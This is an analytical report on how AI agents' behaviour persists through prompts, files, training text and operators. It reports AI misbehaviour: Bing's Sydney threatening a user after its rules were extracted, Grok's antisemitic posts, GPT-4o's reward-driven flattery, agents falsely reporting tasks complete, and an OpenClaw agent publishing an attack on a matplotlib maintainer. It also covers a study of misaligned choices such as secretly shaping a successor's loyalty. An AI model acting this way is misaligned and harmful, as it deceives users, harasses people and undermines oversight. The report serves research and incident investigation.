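In *Rob and Lani's Companion / ChatGPT Migration Guide v1.8*, a user-written guide to moving a companion to another service, readers gather their data, configure the new platform, and then go through a stage of "Testing and Tweaking". This last stage relies on recollection, because users need some idea of what the old persona was like to tweak the new one towards it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes users who kept character descriptions, chat logs and personality prompts because they believed they could rebuild a companion's core identity elsewhere.

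New rules on AI services that simulate human personality took effect in China on 15 July 2026, and several large providers restricted or retired the characters that users had created. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, analysed 89 posts about the change, with about 3,400 comments and replies. Many users tried to recreate their companions on other services. They moved persona descriptions, prompts, chat histories and voice recordings, revised the prompts, and tested whether the new version could recall what they had shared. Some still felt that they were talking to someone else. One, who had known a companion for nearly three years, doubted that copying its memories and character would make it the same companion.

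These users were comparing the new companion with something that was not in the files they had copied. The study can't show how much their corrections changed the companion's behaviour, because the model, the harness and sometimes the format of the history had also changed. Both studies drew on people who discuss their companions online, so they show that the practice exists but provide little evidence of how common it is.

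A user's recollection may be inaccurate. Users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) reports that users noticed a companion's personality drifting even while the model version stayed the same, and quotes one user who felt it was different after every absence. The provider may have made small changes, random sampling may have produced an unusual reply, or the user may have misremembered. If a user corrects a new model for coldness it doesn't have, the persona will end up warmer than the original.

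A user who has saved nothing can still describe an old persona from memory. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, includes replies to a user who wants an earlier storytelling companion back. Claude Fable 5 replied that it had no memories of past conversations and asked the user to describe the story's world. GPT-5.4 offered to find the old voice and suggested that it might have been more lyrical and emotionally attuned. A user who agreed would get the model's guess, which might not match what the user remembers. The benchmark rated both replies unacceptable.

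A persona might even return without a description. One contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *How do your AI companions "come back" in new Chats?* argues that a user's writing style leads the model to answer as the same character, whether or not the user realises it. That style would meet the first condition only if the user picked it up in earlier chats with the companion, rather than having always written that way. The contributor offers no experiment, but an easy one would be to switch off ChatGPT's stored memories and have a friend type the opening message in their own words.

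Users' expectations also led OpenAI to bring back the old weights. After users protested in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said within days of GPT-5's launch that paying users could keep GPT-4o (Fortune, 2026). This affected which model people talked to, so the second condition has to cover the choice of weights as well as training and text. The protesters needed to remember only enough about GPT-4o to want it back, because OpenAI still had a complete copy. A search query can similarly retrieve a long document without containing it.

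### Changing the belief and keeping the assistant the same

These users lost a model and formed their expectations at their own pace, so it's hard to separate the effects of the loss from those of the expectations. An experimenter can instead give everyone the same assistant and vary what they believe about it.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants, in which people solved word puzzles of equal difficulty without an AI assistant. Some participants believed that an adaptive AI interface was helping them. That belief raised their expectations of their own performance, and the expectations stayed higher after the task. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this correlation doesn't show that their expectations were the cause.

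In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), researchers told participants to expect poor performance from a fake AI system. The participants still performed better and responded faster.

Neither result meets the criterion, because the researchers' description supplied the belief and there was no model whose input could change. But the second result shows that telling people an assistant is bad may not make them expect bad results, so a better experiment would have to measure their expectations.

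To meet the first condition, the agent's own behaviour has to cause the difference in belief. One group could spend a week with an agent that asks before every step, and another with an agent that acts at once. Both groups would then get the same agent, with fresh files and a neutral configuration, and the experimenter would record everything they typed. The first group might answer the agent's questions patiently, while the second tells it to get on with the job. If the agent therefore kept asking the first group more questions, the old configuration would have persisted in the users after the experimenter had removed it from everything else.

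### Agents that search for themselves

Strangers can also pass an expectation to an agent by publishing it where the agent's search tool will find it. Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*, Marvin von Hagen, a student from Germany, soon got it to reveal a confidential code name, Sydney, and what appeared to be its list of rules, which he posted on Twitter. When he later asked the chatbot about himself, it searched the web, found his posts and called him a threat. In a tweet preserved in AI Incident Database's *Bing AI Search Tool Reportedly Declared Threats against Users* (2023), he wrote that it also told him "My rules are more important than not harming you".

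Information the chatbot disclosed in one conversation thus affected another through a stranger's posts and a search engine. This meets both conditions, though the posts were closer to a record of past behaviour than to an expectation about the future. The search explains only how the chatbot had access to information about what von Hagen had done. Its hostility must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from the instruction to keep its rules secret or from stories in its training data about machines under threat. One could test this by pasting the same posts into a conversation with search switched off, and by asking about a person who had published nothing. The exchange von Hagen posted has no such controls.

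Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, provides one case that meets the criterion and one that doesn't. In *Grok*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and told it to answer in one word. Grok wrote in its visible reasoning that it had no personal opinions, then searched for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction about Musk in the system prompt, which Grok readily repeated to him. He guessed that the model had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so looked up Musk's views.

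Musk's opinions functioned more like an instruction to Grok, although nobody had given it one. Reading them does not count as remembering, because they did not come from Grok's past behaviour.

xAI confirmed the searches for Musk's views in a statement and described a second problem. Grok had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, and the results included a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". Fortune (2025) quotes the same statement and reports that an earlier version of Grok had used the name the week before. Grok's past behaviour gave the public an idea of what Grok was, people spread that idea as a joke, and the new version used it as information about itself. This closely matches the criterion if the two versions count as the same agent.

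Willison also shows a screenshot of another run, in which Grok instead looked for its own earlier statements about the conflict, found no recent posts, searched the web and answered "Palestine". The screenshot doesn't show whether the articles it found reported anything that Grok had said. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides, which suggests that it had searched for Musk's view because it was asked for its own. This is weak evidence at best, because there were so few runs and the model samples at random.

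xAI responded by editing the prompt. A later post by Willison (2025) reproduces the additions. One tells Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, and not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another tells it to distrust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for them. The meme stayed on the web, but the model was now less likely to read or believe it. The statement gives no rates from before and after the change, so it is unclear how well this worked.

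Public text can reach a model through training as well as through search, and it's hard to tell from the outside which route it took. Gwern's *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory* lists a 2024 article by the journalist Kevin Roose about trying to repair his "tainted reputation with chatbots". Roose had published a transcript of his conversation with Sydney in 2023. If a later chatbot speaks badly of him with its search tool off, the likely source is its weights. If it does so only with search on, it's probably reading about him.

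### User ratings as a training signal

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores the model's responses with several reward signals during reinforcement learning, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

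An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The training favours the flattering reply once w exceeds 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Below that, the ratings only narrow the gap between the replies.

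A rating is a reaction to something the model has written, and it changes the training, so it formally meets both conditions. What one user liked in March can affect the replies every user gets in May. However, a rating records approval of one reply and may involve no expectation about the next. It is better described as a human judgement of past behaviour that OpenAI trained into the weights.

The update also changed how ChatGPT uses memory, the feature that carries information about a user from one chat to another. OpenAI reports that user memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but says it has no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. That would be an interaction, as with the agent that needed both of its reminders, but OpenAI gives no results for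 the separate changes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The company's expert testers come closer to meeting the criterion. They spend a lot of time with each new model before its release, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in a small trial seemed to like it, so the testers' sense of how the model should behave had no effect on the release and didn't act as memory at that point. Four days after the rollout began, OpenAI started restoring the previous version. It has since said that such judgements can block a launch, which would give the testers' expectations a regular way to affect which weights people use.

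### Text about AI in the training data

People express most of their expectations of AI systems in novels, news reports, research papers and forum posts, not in ratings. Developers collect such writing to pretrain models, which means teaching them to predict text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this material affects behaviour by training models from scratch on different versions of it.

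They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens:

- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text, with whatever it contained about AI.
- For the filtered model, the researchers removed text about AI, and text that mentioned other intelligent non-human characters in a negative way. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data.
- A third model learned from the unfiltered text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave badly.
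- A fourth learned from the unfiltered text plus a similar amount of invented documents in which AI systems face the same temptations and behave well.

The invented documents included news articles, papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction. The researchers then told the models that they were AI assistants and gave them 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable and one misaligned action. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own goals. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles, and the invented documents covered the situations in them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

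| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time, so the 51% is hard to tell from guessing. The extra stories of bad behaviour made no difference to results on the textbook scenarios. The stories of good behaviour had a large effect on both sets of scenarios. The filtered model is the most informative about memory, because only that comparison removes text that people had written. Removing that text lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points on one set and 18 on the other.

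All four models then went through the same further training on conversations and preferences. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with the stories of good behaviour 9%. The model with the stories of bad behaviour also chose it less often than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. The good examples could also be added late. When they appeared only in the last 1% of base training, the rate after the further training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout.

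These are strong results for the second condition, within the limits of small models, multiple-choice questions and one training run per condition. Tice and colleagues didn't set out to test the first condition, and their experiment doesn't test it. The invented documents describe events that never happened, and much of the older text about AI is fiction from before language models existed. A model trained on that fiction learns what the public already believed about AI. A published account of what Sydney did in 2023, by contrast, records the behaviour of a real system. But a later model trained on that account would be learning about a predecessor, and could be said to remember the events only if successive models count as one agent. An experiment on memory would need a narrower filter that removes reports of how earlier models behaved but keeps the fiction.

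### Does this count the same memory twice?

Someone could grant all of this and still object to listing people as a memory substrate. Expectations don't act on a model directly. An operator has to type something, edit a file, click a button or publish a post, and the report already has a place for each of these among the prompts, files and weights. Let E be the operator's expectation and T the text that reaches the model. With the weights, the harness and its tools fixed,

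p(action | T, E) = p(action | T)

Once T is given, E makes no further difference, so an investigator who lists both the persona file and the operator who wrote it from experience counts the same lesson twice.

This is right for a single model call, but it applies equally to the retrieval store, whose contents also reach the model only as text. People still count the store as memory because it keeps information while that text is absent from the model's input, and an operator can do the same.

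Suppose an agent's persona file, which tells it to ask before every release, disappears with no backup. The operator who has worked with the agent for a year writes a new one from recollection. With invented numbers, the probability that the agent asks first might be:

| Situation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Original file in place | 0.90 |
| File lost | 0.10 |
| File lost, newcomer writes a replacement | 0.30 |
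| File lost, original operator writes a replacement | 0.85 |

The newcomer's file raises the probability by 0.20, even though the newcomer has never seen the agent at work. This part reflects a prior belief, since any sensible person might ask for some caution. The original operator's file adds another 0.55, and if the two people are otherwise equally good at writing such files, this part must come from the operator's knowledge of the agent. No file contained that knowledge between the loss and the rewriting, so someone who counted only files and weights would expect the old behaviour to be gone for good.

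An investigator would have to rule out other copies before concluding that the operator's expectations acted as memory. If the operator looked up the old wording in a chat log, the log held the memory and the operator only knew where to find it. Errors in the operator's recollection can help identify the source. An operator who remembers the agent as more cautious than it was will write a stricter file. If the rebuilt agent is also more cautious than the original, its character probably came from the operator's recollection.

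As with a summary and the message behind it, editing the new file would stop the behaviour today, but the operator might put the line back next week.

### Replacing the operator

The direct test is to replace the operator while keeping the model and files the same. In the simplest version, the experimenter copies an agent that one person has run for months, including its weights, harness, files and stored history. The original operator continues with one copy, and an equally skilled newcomer takes over the other. Both give their copies the same kinds of work for several weeks. If the copies come to behave differently, something that the original operator had and the files lacked was keeping the behaviour stable.

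A newcomer also lacks practice, so the difference might come from general familiarity with agents. Swapping two experienced operators, one used to a cautious agent and one used to a bold agent, avoids this problem. If the bold agent becomes more cautious under its new operator and the cautious agent becomes bolder, the behaviour is following the people. The experimenter should also ask each operator before the swap how cautious they would like an agent to be, because people who prefer caution may have made their first agent cautious and would do the same to any other. Assigning operators to agents at random at the outset would solve this second problem, but the experimenter would then have to wait months for them to get used to each other.

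As a further check, the experimenter can restore the agent's starting state and replay one operator's messages and edits exactly from the logs, with no operator involved. If the behaviour is the same, the expectation acted through the recorded text, as it must if the objection is right.

Such a test needs many people. By the formula given earlier, telling 0.90 from 0.80 takes about 196 independent runs per arm, but runs under the same operator are correlated. If each operator supervises m runs and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of runs grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 runs per operator and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8, so each arm needs about 940 runs and 47 operators. The project at Socket would otherwise suit this test, but it would supply only one operator because one maintainer wrote all the changes to its agents' instructions.

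None of the studies of companions, placebo effects or training data ran this test. In the companion studies, the person stayed the same while the model changed. Kosch and colleagues changed people's beliefs but used no model, and Tice and colleagues changed the training text but had no operator. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) runs the reverse test, keeping the stored memory and changing the model that reads it. It compares four common memory formats and separates the losses that occur in writing, retrieving and reading the memory. The same breakdown would also work for an operator's memory. The operator may never have noticed one of the agent's habits, may not think of it when rewriting a file, or may describe it in words that the model interprets differently.

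## Field studies, forensic examinations and incident reports

Most of the experiments described so far took place in settings that researchers had built and could reset. In ordinary use, an agent interacts with strangers, its files change from day to day, and usually nobody has saved its state from just before it did something surprising. Researchers can still run field experiments by configuring several agents differently and releasing them into the same environment. After an unplanned event, investigators have to rely on the records that the agent, its operator and the model's provider happened to keep.

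### Thirteen agents on a social network

Moltbook is a discussion site, similar to Reddit, where AI agents write the posts and comments. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues at Columbia University (2026) report a week-long experiment there with 13 OpenClaw agents. A timer started a session for each agent every 20 minutes, which would give 504 sessions per agent in a week. The team counted about 400 and mentions rate limits, server problems and manual restarts. All 13 agents had the same checklist for each session: answer comments on their own posts, read the 25 newest posts, comment on three that interested them, vote, follow other agents, and write a post if they had something to say.

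One agent kept OpenClaw's default files and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of the other 12, the researchers changed the persona file (SOUL.md), the model, or the rules in AGENTS.md. The contradiction column counts phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but" per 100 sentences.

| What differed | Agent | Mean words per post or comment | Contradictions | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Default, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.9 | 10.8 | 8 |
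| Persona | Oracle | 9.3 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Persona | Mirror | 84.3 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Persona | Contrarian | 122.1 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Persona | Explainer | 261.5 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Model | GPT 5.4 | 95.6 | 15.4 | 1 |
| Model | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 144.5 | 13.6 | 6 |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 190.9 | 20.2 | 1 |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.7 | 215.9 | 16.3 | 5 |
| Rules | High autonomy, with memory | 89.0 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Rules | Low autonomy, with memory | 84.5 | 4.8 | 4 |
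| Rules | High autonomy, no memory | 66.2 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Rules | Low autonomy, no memory | 93.2 | 7.0 | 11 |

The abstract calls the persona file "the dominant behavioral lever" and cites the spread in length. The longest average length among the persona agents is 28 times the shortest, compared with 2.3 times among the models, including the default agent's Gemini.

Most of that factor of 28 comes from one agent, Oracle. Its file included the line "one precise sentence beats a paragraph", and it wrote nine words at a time. Without Oracle, the longest average is 3.1 times the shortest, not far above the figure for the models. The researchers chose the personas to be as different as possible, whereas the models were all general-purpose assistants. A test with four talkative personas and one very small model might have shown a larger difference between models than between personas.

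The experiment supports the narrower claim that a persona file with instructions about length can greatly change the output length of an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The four personas were not tested on any other model, so it is unknown whether Opus 4.7 would also have cut its 216 words to nine.

The message that started each session differed too. It told the default and persona agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", the rules agents to follow AGENTS.md, and the model agents to engage with the platform. The persona agents were therefore reminded of the file under test about 400 times. The different wording also makes comparisons with the default agent harder to interpret. All four rules agents contradicted others less often than the default agent did, which Wilson and colleagues attribute to the changes in AGENTS.md. But all five agents had the same default SOUL.md, which tells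 the agent to have opinions and allows it to disagree, and only the default agent's message pointed to that file.

Each condition had only one agent, and an agent's sessions share its notes, its earlier conversations and the communities it happened to join first. If the correlation between sessions were 0.2, then by the formula used for operators in the previous section, 400 sessions would be equivalent to about five independent ones (400 divided by 1 + 399 × 0.2). A difference as large as Oracle's is easily big enough to remain credible with a sample that small, but many of the smaller differences may not be.

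The results on memory are the least secure. With high autonomy, the agent without memory visited fewer communities than the agent with memory (5 compared with 8), but with low autonomy it visited more (11 compared with 4). Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory forms no attachment to particular communities, but this would predict more communities without memory in both pairs. The agent that visited 11 communities also had a rule against joining new ones without careful consideration, and it wrote the longest posts in its group despite a rule to prefer short ones. Testing several agents per condition would have shown whether these differences were due to chance.

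It is also unclear how much memory these agents lost. Their rules barred them from reading or writing memory files, and the researchers wiped the files each session. But OpenClaw kept one continuous session per agent between triggers and summarised it when it grew too long. Unless the wipe included that session, earlier posts could still reach the model through the prompt history.

Wilson and colleagues conclude in the body of the paper that no layer dominates in every case, which fits their figures better than the abstract does. But they still describe the model's effect on the choice of communities as surprisingly small, although two of the four alternative models posted only in the general community and another posted in six communities.

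### What an agent leaves on disk

A field experimenter knows each agent's configuration from the start. An investigator who arrives after the event first has to know where the traces are. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, worked this out for OpenClaw by comparing disk images:

1. They read the source code to see where the software might store data.
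2. They installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine and saved an image of the whole disk.
3. They carried out one action, such as setting up the agent or sending it a request, and saved another image.
4. A program compared the two images and listed every file that was new, missing, renamed or altered, along with changed timestamps. They filtered out the operating system's background activity.
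5. They opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had put in.

Nearly everything specific to the agent was in one hidden folder. These traces are the most useful for locating a cause:

| Trace | What it can establish | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and their results, changes of model, points of compaction | Deleting a session only renames its transcript, but the index no longer lists it |
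| Configuration file and its backups | The model, channels and permissions at roughly a given time | The backups are occasional snapshots |
| Workspace files | The persona, rules and curated memory | They show today's text, which may have changed since the incident |
| Timer definitions and run histories | Actions that no user message directly preceded | A user may have asked for the timer weeks earlier |
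| Register of sub-agents | Tasks that the agent delegated | Entries may disappear after an hour |
| Runtime logs | Available tools, start and end of each tool call | The software deletes logs older than 24 hours |

The transcripts are the richest of these records. Each tool call shares an identifier with its result, so an investigator can match the two and build a timeline. A tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript. Transcripts can also preserve older versions of a file, because they record what the model read or wrote with its tools. If the agent rewrote its own persona, the transcript may contain both the old and new wording. Transcripts do not record edits that the operator made in a text editor.

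In a sub-agent's transcript, messages marked as the user's can come from the main agent, so someone searching for human instructions could mistake the main agent's instructions for a person's. The user may have seen far less than a transcript contains, because with some models the software forwards only the text marked as final.

For several leading models, the transcript contains only the provider's summary of the reasoning and an encrypted version that investigators can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but the experiments with misleading hints showed that even complete written reasoning can omit something that influenced the answer.

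The most serious gap is that OpenClaw doesn't store the complete context window that the model received. If the model fetched a note with a search tool, the transcript contains the result. If the harness loaded a file by itself, the report of what it loaded may be missing or show only the latest state. An investigator may then be able to prove that an instruction was in MEMORY.md that day, but not that the model received it.

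Gruber and Hilgert sort all this evidence into five "planes": reasoning, identity and configuration, knowledge, communication, and actions. Investigators can use these as a checklist. An earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for groups of agents, recovered no reasoning traces or structured records of tool use, partly because it hadn't treated them as kinds of evidence to look for. All the evidence recovered in that study, and in another of the ChatGPT mobile app, fits into the five planes, but this is a modest test because the planes are broad.

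The planes classify evidence by what it is about, so they do not correspond one-to-one with the memory substrates. SOUL.md counts as configuration, but it also holds experience if the agent has edited it. The weights and the operator's recollection are not on the disk. The files name the model, but if a provider changed the model and kept the name, the disk might not show the change.

### Different traces from the same request

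When Gruber and Hilgert repeated an action under fixed conditions, the agent did not always leave the same traces. If asked for a reminder, it could create a timer or add a line to HEARTBEAT.md, the checklist it reads at regular intervals. They explain that such differences arise because the model samples its output at random, the harness assembles the context from files that keep changing, and outside services don't always return the same answer.

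Configuration files, stored credentials and the folder layout were the same each time, but the model's reasoning, tool choices and written notes varied. Someone may therefore have asked for a reminder even if there is no timer on the disk, and two disks with different traces may come from the same request.

The study covered one operating system and a set of representative actions, and left out main memory and network traffic. It shows which traces exist, but it didn't test whether investigators who use the catalogue identify the right cause. In the last stage, an investigator links an action back to a user's message, a memory entry, a timer or the agent's own reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert describe this stage as interpretation. Confirming such a link requires rerunning the agent, which developers are in the best position to do.

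### Old instructions in Grok's prompt

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI traced this to the harness, the software around the model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's statement at length, and a Dutch web page, *groks instructies*, reproduces it with the full list of outdated instructions involved. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update made the harness add these instructions to Grok's input. xAI noticed the posts the next morning and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m.

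xAI then ran what it called "multiple ablations", a form of removal test, to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the passage that names them. One line described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two were instructions to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI deleted the whole set of added instructions, then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the offensive replies to confirm that the problem was gone.

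This is good evidence because xAI altered the suspected text and ran the system again. But the statement doesn't give rates, the number of runs or results for single lines, so readers can't tell whether one line would have been enough or all three were needed.

xAI's explanation also involves a second source. According to the statement, the lines made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, so in those cases the harm required both the lines and the posts. This doesn't account for everything, since Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came unprompted.

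The company said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model and that no other service using its models was affected. This suggests that the weights weren't enough by themselves, although those services may also have lacked the hostile threads. The weights may still have contributed. The added lines don't mention Hitler or Jews, so that content must have come from the threads, other text in the input or training. Giving the same lines and threads to another company's model would help to separate these sources.

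Another instruction may have contributed. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X*, reports that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the weekend of 4 July to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The statement doesn't discuss this change. If that instruction was still in place during the ablations, they show that it wasn't enough to produce the posts without the three lines, but not whether the three lines would have been enough without it.

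### A coding agent that became forgetful

Early in 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it was getting worse. Anthropic investigated and published a post-mortem in April. As Willison (2026) summarises it, the models were not to blame, and the decline came from three changes to the harness:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April.
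- On 26 March it began clearing the model's older reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The harness should have done this once, but a bug made it repeat the deletion on every later turn. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt to make the model less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, this lowered the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

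The bug of 26 March removed Claude's scratchpad, the reasoning behind its earlier steps, from the model's input. Anthropic said this made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive". Salle and colleagues saw no such harm to Claude Opus 4.6, one of the affected models, but their test was small, and the bug affected ordinary sessions that people resumed after a break.

The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the API, through which other software uses the models directly, did not have these problems. Comparing Claude Code with the API resembles a swap test that keeps the model the same and changes the harness, but it is less controlled because people use the API for different work.

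Each change affected different users at different times, so the result looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. According to InfoQ (2026), the company's own checks missed the faults because staff used different builds from the public, the deletion bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the prompt change. If that means the success rate fell from 80% to 77%, detecting it would take about 2,900 runs per arm by the sample-size formula given earlier.

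Outside the company, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Lower effort and missing reasoning could each make an agent edit before it has read enough, so we can't tell from the logs how much each contributed to the change.

Of the three changes, only the lower effort was active from 4 to 25 March. It overlapped with the deletion bug from 26 March to 7 April, and only the bug was active from 8 April until its repair on 10 April. An auditor could compare these periods, and within each one compare sessions resumed after an idle period with unbroken ones, since the bug affected only the resumed sessions.

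Anthropic now plans to roll out changes gradually and have more of its staff use the public builds. A gradual rollout can also serve as an insertion test if the company randomly chooses who gets the change first.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

xAI and Anthropic could examine and rerun their own software. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts, had to investigate an agent that belonged to a stranger. In February 2026, as Willison (2026) reported at the time, an agent running on OpenClaw proposed a small performance improvement to the library. Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice.

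Shambaugh collected the evidence in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series on his own site, The Shamblog. According to The Decoder, the agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February and denied having ordered or read the attack. The operator also supplied the agent's SOUL.md, which describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes the instruction "Don't stand down" and a request to push back when necessary.

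The file's omissions may matter as much as these lines. Wilson and colleagues print the default SOUL.md of an OpenClaw version from two months later. That default includes instructions to be careful with anything public and to ask before acting externally when in doubt. The Rathbun file contains neither. Its "only real rule" prohibits obnoxious behaviour and leaking private information, and is followed by "Everything else is fair game."

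The operator's messages worked in the same direction. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, and usually replied "you respond, dont ask me" when it reported a comment on its work. These replies might have overridden the default caution even if the persona file had contained it.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person posing as an AI wrote it. Part of his evidence is a timeline of the agent's GitHub activity, in which the post appeared eight hours into a continuous 59-hour stretch, with activity at regular intervals day and night. This pattern makes a human impostor unlikely. It is weaker evidence on whether the operator directed the agent because, as Shambaugh acknowledges, the operator could have sent a message at any time during those 59 hours.

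The agents that Shapira and colleagues observed very rarely set up recurring tasks for themselves without explicit instructions. Rathbun's operator had told the agent to create timers for almost everything and manage them itself, which makes its long unattended activity less surprising.

If the agent acted alone, the combative lines in SOUL.md may have come from the operator or from the agent's own edits. The operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" was added, and said that the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh publicly asked for the file's history. Full transcripts might show how the line was added. If they contain a tool call that wrote it, the agent added it, and the preceding messages may show why. If the line is missing from one reading of the file and present in the next, with no tool call between them that could have added it, a person or another program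 probably did.

The agent's own statements are little help. In a comment quoted on The Shamblog, it wrote that after the incident its operator had advised it not to waste tokens arguing. Shambaugh points out that the agent also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself that advice.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of incidents reported on X, is more confident, stating that further investigation appeared to indicate "strategic misalignment, rather than malicious prompting". The public evidence doesn't support this much confidence. Shambaugh estimates a one-in-five chance that the operator directed the agent, and the evidence doesn't separate the effect of the persona file from that of the model that read it. The operator had switched between models from several providers, and Shambaugh's account doesn't identify the one that wrote the post.

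A rerun could address both points if the operator kept the files. Investigators would restore the agent to its state just before Shambaugh closed the proposal, replace GitHub with an imitation, and compare the published SOUL.md with the default file on each of the operator's models. They would also have to leave the operator's standing instructions out of half the runs.

### When the incident doesn't happen again

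Such a rerun might not reproduce the incident, even with the right cause in place. Incidents become known because they are unusual, and with many agents running, even rare behaviour can occur regularly. Wilson and colleagues put the number of verified agents on Moltbook at over 200,000. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking somebody in a given week, about 20 would do so every week. An investigator who reran one of those 20 through 100 simulated weeks would have a 99% chance of seeing no attack.

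If an action never occurs in n independent runs, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three hundred runs without the action therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but the persona file could still have raised the rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

One way around this is to measure a more common step that leads towards the action. For the Rathbun agent, that step might be looking up personal information about the maintainer, or drafting a complaint that it doesn't publish. Another way is to start the reruns from the point in the transcript where the plan first appears, then move the starting point back step by step. Neither method gives the rate of the attack itself, but both can show which memory makes an attack more likely.

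### An order of work for investigators

The order below puts the steps that destroy no evidence first and leaves the expensive reruns until there are only a few candidates.

1. **Stop the agent's timers and copy the disk before restarting anything.** OpenClaw clears old logs when its logger starts, so a restart can delete evidence. Its background process can also rewrite MEMORY.md. Ask the provider for its records, and ask the operator to write down what they remember and what they told the agent.

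2. **Establish the action from its effects.** In several of the cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. Check the tool's result and the affected account or file, whatever the agent said about them.

3. **Reconstruct what the model received in the call that produced the action.** Record the model, the instructions, the loaded files, the search results and any summary, and mark which of these are inferences. A note that never reached the model can have had an effect only through the harness, another person or an earlier step.

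4. **List what changed before the behaviour began.** Include the harness version, the prompts, the reasoning settings, the model and the operator, as well as the agent's own files. The offensive Grok posts began within hours of one update, whereas the decline of Claude Code had three causes, which Anthropic introduced over about six weeks.

5. **Trace each candidate back to its writer.** Look for the tool call, the edit by hand, the summary or the outside post that produced it. Find the other copies at the same time, so that the removal test covers them all.

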